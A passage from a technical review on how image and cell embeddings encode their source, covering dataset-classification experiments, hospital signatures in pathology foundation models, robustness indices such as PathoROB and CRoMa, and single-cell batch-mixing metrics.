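These measurements come from one type of cancer. In a collection with many organs, differences between organs would presumably account for some of the leading components, so the site signature would rank lower even if it were just as strong.

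### Naming the dataset in natural images

The same test was applied earlier to everyday photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced it as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve object recognition collections and trained a linear classifier to identify which collection an image came from. They described the images with simple hand-designed features, such as tiny thumbnails and counts of edge directions. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

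Some of this was unsurprising, since one collection held city streets and another held single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier still reached 61% accuracy, against 20% by chance. The cars differed between collections, with more side views in one and more racing cars in another.

Torralba and Efros attribute the differences to several causes, including what people choose to collect and how they photograph it. They call the second "capture bias", and *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) uses the term for both the device and the photographer's preferred viewpoint and lighting. Only the device resembles a scanner effect. A dataset with more racing cars is more like a hospital that treats more advanced cancers, because the subject matter really is different and a good encoder should record that difference.

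Thirteen years later, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tried the same task with datasets built to be broad. The main test used YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from a general web crawl). A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

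That network was trained on dataset labels throughout. An experiment with a frozen encoder is closer to the situation in pathology. Liu and He pretrained an encoder to fill in hidden parts of images, without dataset labels, then trained a single linear layer on its output to identify the dataset. The linear layer reached 76.2% accuracy when the encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, a separate collection, and 78.4% when it was pretrained on the three collections themselves. A network of the same design, trained throughout on dataset labels, reached 82.9%. The encoder had therefore kept most of what a network could learn about the source, though it was never trained to identify it.

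Liu and He interpret the result as evidence that networks pick up patterns in content. When they blurred the training and test images, added noise, shifted the colours or reduced the resolution, accuracy mostly stayed above 75%. It was still 68.4% when images were shrunk to 32 pixels a side. Features from a network trained only to tell the three datasets apart were also somewhat useful for recognising objects. A linear layer on top of these features classified ImageNet's 1,000 categories with 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights.

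### What the dataset classifiers use

To find the source of the signal, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, converted every image in the same three collections into several forms, each of which keeps some kinds of information and drops others. They then trained a new classifier on each form. Their training runs were shorter, so the reference accuracy on unaltered images was 82.0%.

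| Form of the image | Accuracy in naming the dataset |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of estimated depth | 73.1% |
| Broad shapes only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Map of object categories | 69.8% |
| Caption of a paragraph | 66.1% |
| Caption of a sentence | 63.8% |
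| Boxes with object names | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

The accuracies overlap, so they cannot be added up or turned into shares of the signal. The most informative result comes from the captions, which can hardly preserve a file's compression. A classifier given only the captions was still right almost twice as often as chance, so the collections clearly differ in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has many digital graphics. Average colour also helps identify the collection, mainly because YFCC's images are darker.

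Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) object in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, emphasizing technical traces instead. They point out that the collections differ in original image size. Software resizes every image to the same dimensions before training, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The corruptions that Liu and He applied do not necessarily erase these traces.

To test whether image size can reveal the dataset, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and fed them to three networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of the textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. Since the textures have no content, size alone must have determined these answers.

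Two further experiments are harder to interpret. When the researchers shrank all images to 112 pixels a side and enlarged them again, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%, but this step also destroys image detail. Networks trained on the difference between each image and a resized copy scored 88 to 89%, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. The difference images still contain the fine edges of the photographed objects, so they isolate the traces of resizing less cleanly than the textures do.

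Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content by clustering instead. They embedded the images with DINOv2, an encoder pretrained by self-distillation, and clustered the embeddings into three groups without using labels. With the best possible matching of groups to datasets, 47% of images were in the group matched to their own dataset. Agreement between groups and datasets was 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. They conclude that most of the apparent difference in content vanishes.

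A small calculation suggests that this claim is too strong. Suppose there are three kinds of image and three datasets, and a different kind makes up half of each dataset, with the other two kinds making up a quarter each. The datasets clearly differ in content, yet sorting the images perfectly by kind would match the datasets for only 50% of images, and the agreement measure would be 5.4, similar to the reported values. Clustering finds the largest groups in the data, and a dataset can be distinctive without being one of those groups. The captions in the study by Zeng and colleagues show that content alone supports considerably more than 47%.

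For someone looking for batch effects, the artefacts that Saleknia and Sabokrou regard as a nuisance are the thing to look for. Their own frozen-encoder result bears on this. A linear probe on DINOv2 embeddings named the dataset with 66.9% accuracy, compared with 85.7% when they also retrained the last part of the encoder. Pretraining seems to have made some of the source information harder to reach while leaving plenty that a linear probe could use. (They trained on 10,000 images per dataset where Liu and He used a million, so nobody should compare the 66.9% directly with the earlier 78.4%.)

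### Camera and compression traces

The argument over content arises because no one assigned the images to the collections at random. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, avoided this problem by creating the technical differences themselves. They gave each training image in two standard photograph collections a randomly chosen setting for one kind of processing, such as one of six levels of JPEG compression or one of three degrees of sharpening. Because the settings were random, image content could not predict them. They trained a linear probe on the embeddings from each of 47 frozen encoders to predict the setting.

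The probes did best on encoders trained to match images with their captions, such as the widely used CLIP. On these encoders, accuracy could exceed 80% for compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing, although the changes are often too subtle for people to notice. Accuracy was generally lowest on self-supervised encoders. The interpolation method used in resizing was the hardest setting to recover, but accuracy on the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected by chance.

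Cameras are harder to study because people who own a certain camera may also photograph certain things. Ramos and colleagues collected over 350,000 Flickr photographs with their camera records and put different photographers in the training and test sets. They also masked the central 95% of every image, which made the subject nearly impossible to recognise. Probes on all the caption-trained encoders still correctly identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, against a chance level of 11%. These scores are low in absolute terms, but the encoders had only the border of each image as input.

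The researchers also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a database. One encoder that did this almost perfectly fell below 85% when the other pictures in the database came from the same type of camera as the query. The camera's signature could therefore influence the match more than the subject did.

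Self-supervised training usually involves strong random changes to image colour and shape, which caption-based training mostly lacks. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference. They trained a caption-based model with and without such changes, and the changes reduced the traces. They could not determine the cause for the published encoders, because many of these rely on private data and undisclosed methods.

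In pathology, self-supervised encoders still carry strong hospital signatures. This is probably because the random changes usually applied to training images, such as blurring and colour shifts, resemble the effects of sharpening and compression but not those of a thicker section or a different fixative.

### Real differences between patients

Hospitals, like photo collections, do not receive their material at random. Kömen and colleagues acknowledge that unknown biological differences may explain part of their probes' results. They chose TCGA slides with similar diagnoses and biopsy sites, but disease stage still varied between sources.

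From the published counts, we can calculate how much tumour stage could have helped a probe identify the source. If a probe knew every patient's T stage (the size and local spread of the tumour) and always guessed the source where that stage is most common, it would be right about 42% of the time with sources weighted equally, compared with 20% by chance. Much of that advantage comes from differences in record-keeping. One source never used subdivisions such as T2a, while others used them often, and merging the subdivisions lowers the figure to 29%. Both figures are far below the 90% that linear probes reached, and a patch an eighth of a millimetre across reveals little about the size of a tumour.

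Stage is only one characteristic, and tissue may differ in ways that no one recorded. But other evidence points the same way. In the study by Howard and colleagues, a broader set of clinical characteristics identified the hospital only weakly. The balanced designs of de Jong and colleagues and of PathoROB rule out the simplest biological explanation, that hospitals supplied different diseases. Ruling out different grades or ages within a disease would require two images of the same tissue.

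### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe learned in its own training rather than how the encoder organised the embeddings. Researchers in language processing ran into this problem when they trained probes to read grammar from word embeddings. A flexible probe with enough training data can memorise which words are nouns, even if the encoder has not organised words by grammar.

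In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking a probe by training the same probe to predict random tags. Each word in the vocabulary is given one tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Since the tags mean nothing, the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

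A linear probe predicted part of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two probes, but the second could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

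For hospitals, the equivalent control is to give each patient a random hospital label, shared by all of that patient's patches. The control score depends on how researchers split the data. In the language experiments, most words in the test set also appeared in training, so a probe could score well by memorising them. If the split is by patient, no test patient appears in training, so memorising the training patients doesn't help and the control score should be at chance. A higher score would show that patches from the same patient were in both sets.

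Two experiments from other fields are consistent with this reasoning. Liu and He drew three pseudo-datasets at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could perfectly memorise up to 10,000 training images per set, but its accuracy on new images stayed at 33%. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of networks that process sequences, similarly shuffled the labels of whole sequences. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes' average accuracy was between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes' accuracy was at least 99.97%.

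The patient split therefore does most of what a control task would do, and the high scores in pathology are unlikely to come from memorisation. A control task is most useful when the split is doubtful or there are too few slides for the nominal chance level to be reliable.

A high control score can be ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that an embedding cannot contain information about a random task. If an embedding identifies individual words, any probe can partly recover any labelling of those words from it. Similarly, if an encoder's embeddings identify individual slides, random slide labels would be easy to learn under a careless split, and both the encoder and the split would contribute to the high score.

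Another response is to measure how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels, as well as how accurately it predicts them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. A signature that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a shorter message than one that takes a large probe and a lot of data. For site signatures, this measure could distinguish between encoders on which linear probes all reach 98% or 99% accuracy.

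### When a probe fails

A probe that beats a properly calculated baseline on new patients proves that the embedding contains information about the source. Failure is weaker evidence, because a different probe or more data might still reveal that information.

Hospitals can differ in ways that a linear probe misses. Suppose one coordinate averages zero at two hospitals, but its standard deviation is 1 at hospital A and 10 at hospital B. Because the averages are equal, ordinary training gives a linear probe a weight of zero on this coordinate, and the probe scores 50%. A rule that assigns a sample to B whenever the coordinate's absolute value exceeds about 2.2 is right 90% of the time. Subtracting each hospital's average from its embeddings, a simple form of batch correction, would not remove this difference.

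The danger is greatest when someone has trained the encoder to defeat a probe, because the probe's failure can look like proof that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They used adversarial training to hide characteristics of the writers until the adversary, a second network trained to predict those characteristics, could do little better than guess. They then froze the encoders and trained new classifiers on the embeddings, which recovered the characteristics well above chance.

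A new classifier can identify the hospital even when the adversary used in training cannot, because the encoder only has to defeat that one adversary, which must keep adjusting as the embeddings change. The new classifier trains on fixed embeddings, for as many steps as necessary. If an encoder's developers report that their own adversary can no longer identify the hospital, the useful test is therefore to freeze the encoder and train several new probes on its embeddings, including nonlinear ones, with data from patients not used to train the encoder or the adversary.

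## Whether neighbours share a disease or a hospital

Searching an archive, clustering and nearest-neighbour classification all depend on the distances between embeddings. A linear probe does not measure whether hospital or disease affects those distances more. A pathologist who searches an archive for cases similar to a difficult tumour gets the slides with the closest embeddings. If hospital has the larger effect, the search can return slides from the same hospital that show a different disease, even when a linear classifier could diagnose every sample correctly.

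### Distances from one tumour patch

Kömen and colleagues (2024) examined these distances in CAMELYON16, which comes from two Dutch hospitals. They drew a tumour patch at random and compared it with 1,000 patches from its own slide, 5,000 from five other cancerous slides at the same hospital, and 5,000 from five cancerous slides at the other hospital. Each slide supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. They then sorted each group by distance from the first patch, using embeddings from CTransPath, Phikon, UNI and Virchow.

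Within the patch's own slide, tumour patches were closer than normal ones, and the two sets of distances were cleanly separated. On other slides, they largely overlapped. The closest patches from the same hospital were clearly closer than the closest from the other hospital. Tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital, so a search for similar tissue could return either.

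The experiment starts from a single patch, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. It also shows that patches from one slide resemble each other for reasons other than sharing a hospital, so a fair count of neighbours has to exclude patches from the same slide.

### Comparing cancer type with medical centre

De Jong and colleagues turned the comparison into a score, the robustness index, using their 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancers and five centres. For every patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. They then divided one total by another:

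R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours have the same cancer type and 40 come from the same centre, that patch alone would give a value of 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that neighbours share a patch's cancer type as often as its centre. De Jong and colleagues expected values in their dataset to range from ¼ for an encoder that captures only the centre to 4 for one that captures only the cancer type.

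Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of the ten foundation models above 1. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74, so the newer version of an encoder was not always better. The chance of two patches sharing either the cancer type or the centre kept falling with distance, even among the most distant patches.

To test whether the centre caused wrong predictions, de Jong and colleagues examined patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer. They used only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied. Among the neighbours with the wrongly predicted cancer, they counted those from the patch's own centre, which they call same-centre confounders. If the centre had no influence, these would make up a fifth of the neighbours with the wrongly predicted cancer. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2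 it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours.

Linear classifiers may have the same problem. Logistic regression failed more often on the patches where nearest-neighbour classifiers had made centre-related errors. This is weaker evidence, because a patch with little recognisable tissue would be hard for both methods.

In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) compared a distance-based classifier with a trained one on whole slides. The 621 slides showed six types of skin tumour and came from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which used different makes of scanner. The distance-based classifier averaged the embeddings of all the patches in a slide, then chose the tumour type whose average embedding was most similar. The trained classifier learned which patches to emphasise. Across eight encoders, its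 balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each tumour type) was about 12 percentage points higher. For the encoder GPFM the gap was almost 19 points, 80.9% against 62.1%.

Meseguer and colleagues also measured how tightly the slides clustered by hospital in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. Encoders with tighter clusters tended to give less accurate classifiers. Clustering accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy for the distance-based classifier and 35% for the trained one. With only eight encoders, that difference is too small to establish that the distance-based method is more sensitive to the hospital. The encoder with the tightest clusters, PLIP, was also trained on the fewest images, which could explain much of its low accuracy.

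### The PathoROB index

The ratio can hide an imbalance because it counts neighbours that share both the cancer and the centre in both its numerator and its denominator. Suppose that 45 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both, four share only the centre, and one shares only the cancer. The ratio is 46/49, or 0.94, which looks nearly even, although four of the five neighbours that share only one of the two share the centre.

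The later version of the index counts only the neighbours that share one of the two. SO stands for "same biology, other centre" and OS for "other biology, same centre". Adding up the counts over all patches gives

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

In the example this is 1/5, or 0.2. The scale runs from 0, where all the informative neighbours share the centre, to 1, where they all share the biology. A score of 0.8 therefore favours biology on this scale but the centre on the older one.

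This is the main score in PathoROB, the 2026 benchmark from Kömen and colleagues. Its four balanced datasets cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, with around 100,000 patches in all, according to BIFOLD. They come from three sources:

- Camelyon has tumour and normal lymph node tissue from two hospitals, with 5,100 patches for each combination.
- TCGA 4×4 has four cancers from four centres, with 360 patches for each combination.
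- TCGA 2×2 has 94 small comparisons, each with two cancers and two centres. Most TCGA centres supplied only some cancers, so this design can include many more of them.
- Tolkach-ESCA has six types of oesophageal tissue from three centres, with 500 patches for each combination.

Although the datasets are balanced, the two kinds of neighbour are not always equally common. For a patch in Tolkach-ESCA, 1,000 patches share its tissue type but not its centre, while 2,500 share its centre but not its tissue type. Choosing neighbours at random would therefore give an index of about 0.29, compared with 0.5 in the other datasets, so a score above 0.9 on Tolkach-ESCA is further above chance than the same score elsewhere.

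The usual summary score averages Camelyon, TCGA 2×2 and Tolkach-ESCA. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports averages for seven published encoders before any fine-tuning, ranging from 0.470 for Phikon-v2 to 0.861 for Virchow2. Most of the differences come from Camelyon. In *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026), Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 on Camelyon and 0.768 on Tolkach-ESCA, while Virchow2 scored 0.799 and 0.954. The paper's own encoder, also called Atlas 2, did best, with 0.940 and 0.964. Several of PathoROB's creators also worked on Atlas 2, so an evaluation by another group would be useful.

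An index of 0.019 means that about 98% of Phikon-v2's informative neighbours share the hospital rather than the disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists surgical technique, as well as staining and scanning, among the differences between centres that the index reflects, so a developer cannot use the index to determine which of them to fix.

### Patches that the index leaves out

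*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports a serious problem with the index on Camelyon. Only 10 to 46% of the patches contributed to the score, depending on the encoder, and the share was below a quarter for more than half of the 20 encoders.

The cause is the number of neighbours, k. PathoROB's procedure finds the k that gives each encoder the best nearest-neighbour accuracy on the biological classes, then uses the median of these values for all encoders. On Camelyon the median was 11. The 11 nearest neighbours of a tumour patch are mostly tumour patches from the same hospital. Neighbours that share both class and hospital, which made up 86 to 93% of the total, help the classifier but do not count towards the index. The first neighbour that did count typically appeared at about rank 149 out of 20,400. A patch with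 no such neighbour among its nearest 11 contributes nothing to the index.

The index can therefore describe different patches for different encoders. UNI's score of 0.11 on Camelyon is based on about 10% of the patches, and Virchow2's score of 0.81 on about 31%. Adding up the counts before dividing also weights patches unequally, since a patch with eleven informative neighbours counts eleven times as much as a patch with one. On the other datasets, the selected k was 61 or 71, and most or all patches contributed. Camelyon, where coverage is lowest, also contributes most to the differences between the encoders' average scores.

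Grisi and colleagues first tried a smaller correction, the Margin-aware Robustness Index (MaRI), which gives closer neighbours more weight. The original index counts a neighbour just inside the limit the same as a near-identical patch. On Camelyon, MaRI changed no pathology encoder's score by more than 0.07 and left the ranking almost the same. Distance weights can change a patch's score only if the patch has both kinds of informative neighbour, as about 5% of contributing patches did for a typical encoder. MaRI also leaves out the same patches as the original index.

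### A margin for every patch

The second solution drops the fixed number of neighbours. For each patch, Grisi and colleagues find the five nearest patches with the same biology from another centre, however far away they are, and average their distances. They do the same for the five nearest patches with other biology from the same centre. If these averages are d_SO and d_OS, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa, is

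CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Suppose a patch's average distance is 0.30 to patches from the same hospital with a different diagnosis, and 0.20 to patches from another hospital with the same diagnosis. The margin is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.20), or 0.2. If we swap the distances, it is −0.2. A positive margin means that biology affects distances around that patch more than the hospital does, and a negative margin means the opposite.

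The margin depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so spreading all the embeddings proportionally further apart does not change it. A margin of 0.2 always means that patches with the wrong diagnosis are 1.5 times as far away as those with the right one. The calculation excludes patches from the same slide. kBET and LISI, two related scores from single-cell biology, measure how well batches mix among the neighbours rather than comparing two distances.

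Grisi and colleagues calculated the margin for all 20,400 Camelyon patches. The table shows nine of their 20 pathology encoders and a control, DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs. "Hospital accuracy" is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour probe that predicts the hospital.

| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Hospital accuracy | Robustness index | Patches in the index | Median margin | Margins of zero or below | Mean of worst tenth |
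|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 95.7% | 0.81 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 95.4% | 0.66 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 92.7% | 0.84 | 38% | 0.19 | 9% | −0.07 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 97.7% | 0.48 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1 million | 97.8% | 0.66 | 17% | 0.08 | 22% | −0.14 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 98.6% | 0.52 | 13% | 0.04 | 37% | −0.21 |
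| UNI | 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.11 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 100.0% | 0.01 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2-B (control) | none | 91.2% | 0.56 | 68% | 0.05 | 35% | −0.18 |

The medians for the 20 pathology encoders ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 were positive. Hibou-L's ordering was so poor that a typical patch had its nearest same-diagnosis patch from the other hospital at rank 9,089, behind most of the patches from its own hospital. For Virchow2, the rank was 111.

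CRoMa covers every patch, but it ranked the encoders in nearly the same order as the original index, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The gaps between encoders changed more than their order. UNI2-h is well ahead of Prov-GigaPath on the index, 0.52 to 0.38, but their median margins are almost equal at 0.04 and 0.01.

Margins for individual patches also show differences that are lost in a single score. Midnight-12k has a slightly higher median than H-optimus-1, but its worst tenth of patches averages −0.35, compared with −0.14 for H-optimus-1. A margin of −0.35 means that the wrong diagnosis from the same hospital is less than half as far away as the right diagnosis from the other hospital. Someone choosing an encoder for a search tool might reasonably prefer H-optimus-1.

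The worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin for every encoder on every dataset, so Grisi and colleagues conclude that no encoder is uniformly robust. They describe the patches with negative margins as dominated by the confounder, but some tumour patches may look much like normal tissue wherever they were made, and could have negative margins even if the embedding contained no information about the hospital. One way to check would be to compare each patch's distances to differently diagnosed patches from its own hospital and from the other one. If those from its own hospital were consistently closer, the diagnosis could not explain the difference.

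Medians were higher on the other datasets, ranging from −0.01 to 0.40 on TCGA 4×4 and from 0.11 to 0.58 on Tolkach-ESCA. The encoders ranked similarly across datasets, with rank correlations of about 0.9. Robustness therefore seems to be partly a stable property of the encoder, although its level depends heavily on the hospitals and tissues tested. Midnight-12k was the main exception, rising from seventh on Camelyon to first on the other two. It was pretrained entirely on TCGA, so familiarity with some of the test material may have helped.

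### An encoder that never saw a slide

DINOv2-B was trained only on photographs, but its median margin on Camelyon was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Training on tissue can evidently make the hospital more prominent relative to the disease, which fits the earlier argument that pretraining objectives reward site information.

The control's margin does not make it a better choice for pathology, because an encoder can have a respectable margin when it captures both the hospital and the disease weakly. The control's nearest-neighbour accuracy in distinguishing tumour from normal tissue was 91.9%, lower than that of any pathology encoder. On TCGA 4×4, it identified the cancer type 60.7% of the time, compared with 88.2% for Midnight-12k, and its median margin was close to zero.

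Among the pathology encoders, diagnostic accuracy is a poor predictor of the margin. CONCH and Hibou-L both distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy on the balanced Camelyon dataset, yet their median margins are the highest and lowest of the group.

The accuracy of the nearest-neighbour hospital probe is much more informative. Its rank correlation was −0.94 with the median margin and about as strong with the original index. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that, for ranking encoders, all three scores add little to this simple probe. CRoMa's main advantage is that it can identify the patches, and perhaps the kinds of patient, for which an otherwise good encoder fails.

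### Margins for whole slides

Some newer encoders combine the patches of a slide into one pretrained embedding. A stain affects the whole slide, so averaging over thousands of patches does not remove its effect, though it might cancel out some of the noise. Grisi and colleagues assembled PCaBiop to test four of these encoders. The set contains 1,000 prostate biopsies, with 250 benign and 250 cancerous from each of two hospitals, Radboud in the Netherlands and the Karolinska in Sweden.

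A nearest-neighbour probe identified the hospital with at least 98.7% accuracy for all four models. Only PRISM had a positive median margin, at 0.26. The median margin was −0.02 for MOOZY, −0.30 for TITAN and −0.41 for Prov-GigaPath's slide encoder. MOOZY recognised cancer slightly better than PRISM, so weaker cancer recognition does not explain its lower margin.

PRISM's results also show that the original index can mislead when it covers few samples. PRISM's index was 0.28, which suggests that the hospital dominates, but only 10% of the biopsies contributed to it. Of all 1,000 biopsies, 71% had positive margins.

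Grisi and colleagues then replaced the two diagnoses with six grades, from benign to the most aggressive cancer, and increased the set to 3,000 biopsies. They compared two grades at a time because, with all six together, each biopsy would have had five times as many candidates of a different grade from its own hospital as candidates of the same grade from the other hospital. All four medians were now negative, from −0.09 for MOOZY to −0.47 for Prov-GigaPath. Neighbouring grades can look alike, so even a small hospital effect may outweigh the difference between them. The new set also contained different biopsies, and Grisi and colleagues caution against attributing the whole change to the finer labels.

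### Why a better index can accompany the same hospital signature

Kömen and colleagues (2024) found that newer encoders generally carried stronger hospital signatures, yet large, recent encoders scored better on PathoROB. These findings are compatible because a linear probe measures how well the hospital can be predicted from the embeddings, while a neighbour count measures whether nearby embeddings share a disease or a hospital.

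In the two-coordinate example from earlier, the hospital averages are +3 and −3 on the site coordinate, so samples with the same diagnosis from different hospitals have averages 6 apart. The biology averages are +1 and −1, so samples with different diagnoses from the same hospital have averages only 2 apart, and the distance between samples depends mainly on the hospital. If a better encoder moves the biology averages to +4 and −4, the distance between diagnoses grows to 8 and diagnosis matters more than hospital. A linear probe identifies the hospital 99.9% of the time in both cases, because the site coordinate is unchanged.

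Real encoders behave similarly. In the data from de Jong and colleagues, linear probes using the shorter version of each embedding identified the centre with 93.2% accuracy from Virchow and 95.7% from Virchow2, yet the older robustness index rose from 0.93 to 1.2. Between UNI and UNI2-h, the probe's accuracy barely changed, from 95.6% to 96.0%, while the index rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Between the two versions of Phikon, however, the centre became slightly easier to predict and the index fell.

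Nearest-neighbour and linear probes also differ in accuracy across PathoROB's datasets. Grisi and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour probes identify the centre with an accuracy ranging from 66% for CONCHv1.5 to 89% for Hibou-L, averaged over Camelyon, TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach-ESCA. BIFOLD reports 88 to 98% for linear probes. The two groups of 20 encoders may not be identical, but the centre's influence on distance clearly varies more between encoders than the accuracy of linear probes, which is already close to its maximum.

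A high index is therefore a good sign for a search tool, but not a guarantee for a linear classifier. However, encoders with higher margins tend to lose less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, as a later section describes.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from larger pretraining sets. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models trained on both images and text. Atlas 2, pretrained on 5.5 million slides, and Virchow2, pretrained on 3.1 million, fit this pattern. But among the 20 encoders tested by Grisi and colleagues, the rank correlation between the number of slides and the median margin on Camelyon is only about 0.2. It rises to about 0.4 without the two Hibou encoders, which did badly despite pretraining on over a million slides each. H0-mini, pretrained on about 6,000 slides, had a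 median margin of 0.17, although it learned by imitating an encoder trained on 500,000.

The number of pretraining slides does not necessarily indicate how varied they are. Meseguer and colleagues note that 85% of Virchow2's pretraining slides came from a single institution. The largest encoders also differ in size and training method, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the data.

Training on images paired with text may help a model represent disease more strongly than hospital, because descriptions of a tumour usually concern its biology rather than the shade of its stain, but it does not do so reliably. CONCH, which was trained this way, matched Virchow2's median margin with less than 1% as many slides. But MUSK, which also used text, had a median margin of only 0.04, and PLIP, trained on images and captions from Twitter, had the strongest hospital clustering in the skin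 tumour study.

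## Batch mixing in single-cell models compared with simple methods

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in an individual cell, producing a list of counts for each cell, most of them zero. Biologists use these lists to sort cells into types, such as T cells, and to combine many experiments into atlases of whole organs. Batch effects seriously hinder this work. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner and colleagues, 2021) lists protocol, reagents, laboratory, sample handling and sequencing depth among their causes.

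Single-cell foundation models usually learn by predicting the expression of hidden genes from the rest of the cell. Biologists can then use the embedding "zero-shot", without further training. In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of foundation models in single-cell biology*, Rosenfield, Lu and colleagues explain that this matters for discovery because someone looking for unknown cell types has no labels to train on. A pathology classifier trained on diagnoses can learn to give little weight to the hospital, but clustering an embedding directly involves no such training, so a group of cells from one laboratory can be mistaken for a new cell type.

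Single-cell biology also has established methods that need little computation and that a foundation model should outperform. The simplest keeps only the highly variable genes (HVG), often the 2,000 whose expression varies most between cells. Korsunsky, Millard and colleagues introduced the Harmony correction method in *Fast, sensitive and accurate integration of single-cell data with Harmony* (2019). Harmony sorts cells into overlapping clusters, estimates how far each batch has shifted within each cluster, and moves every cell by a weighted average of the corrections for its clusters. It repeats this until the clusters stop changing. scVI is a small neural network that compresses each cell into an embedding, then reconstructs the gene counts from the embedding and the batch label together. Because the label already supplies batch information, the embedding needs to encode less of it.

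### Measuring how well batches mix

Three kinds of score are common, and each rewards something slightly different.

kBET, which Büttner, Miao and colleagues introduced in *A test metric for assessing single-cell RNA-seq batch correction*, checks whether the mix of batches around a cell matches the mix in the whole dataset. Suppose two batches are equally large and a cell has 50 neighbours, so we expect 25 from each. If the actual split is 35 to 15, the chi-squared statistic is 10²/25 + 10²/25 = 8. This exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% threshold, so the neighbourhood fails. The final score is the share of neighbourhoods that pass. It depends on the number of neighbours, because the same 70/30 split among ten cells gives a statistic of only 1.6 and passes.

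LISI measures the effective number of groups in a cell's neighbourhood. It is 1 divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares, so a 50/50 split gives 2, a 70/30 split gives 1.72, and a single group gives 1. High values are good when the groups are batches, but low values are good when they are cell types, because a cell's neighbours should be of its own type. Luecken and colleagues rescale both versions to run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

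The silhouette compares a cell's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

For cell types, a value near 1 is best because it means the types are well separated. Researchers rescale the average to (s + 1)/2, so types that overlap completely score 0.5 rather than 0. Batches should overlap, so their score is 1 − |s|, calculated within each cell type and then averaged.

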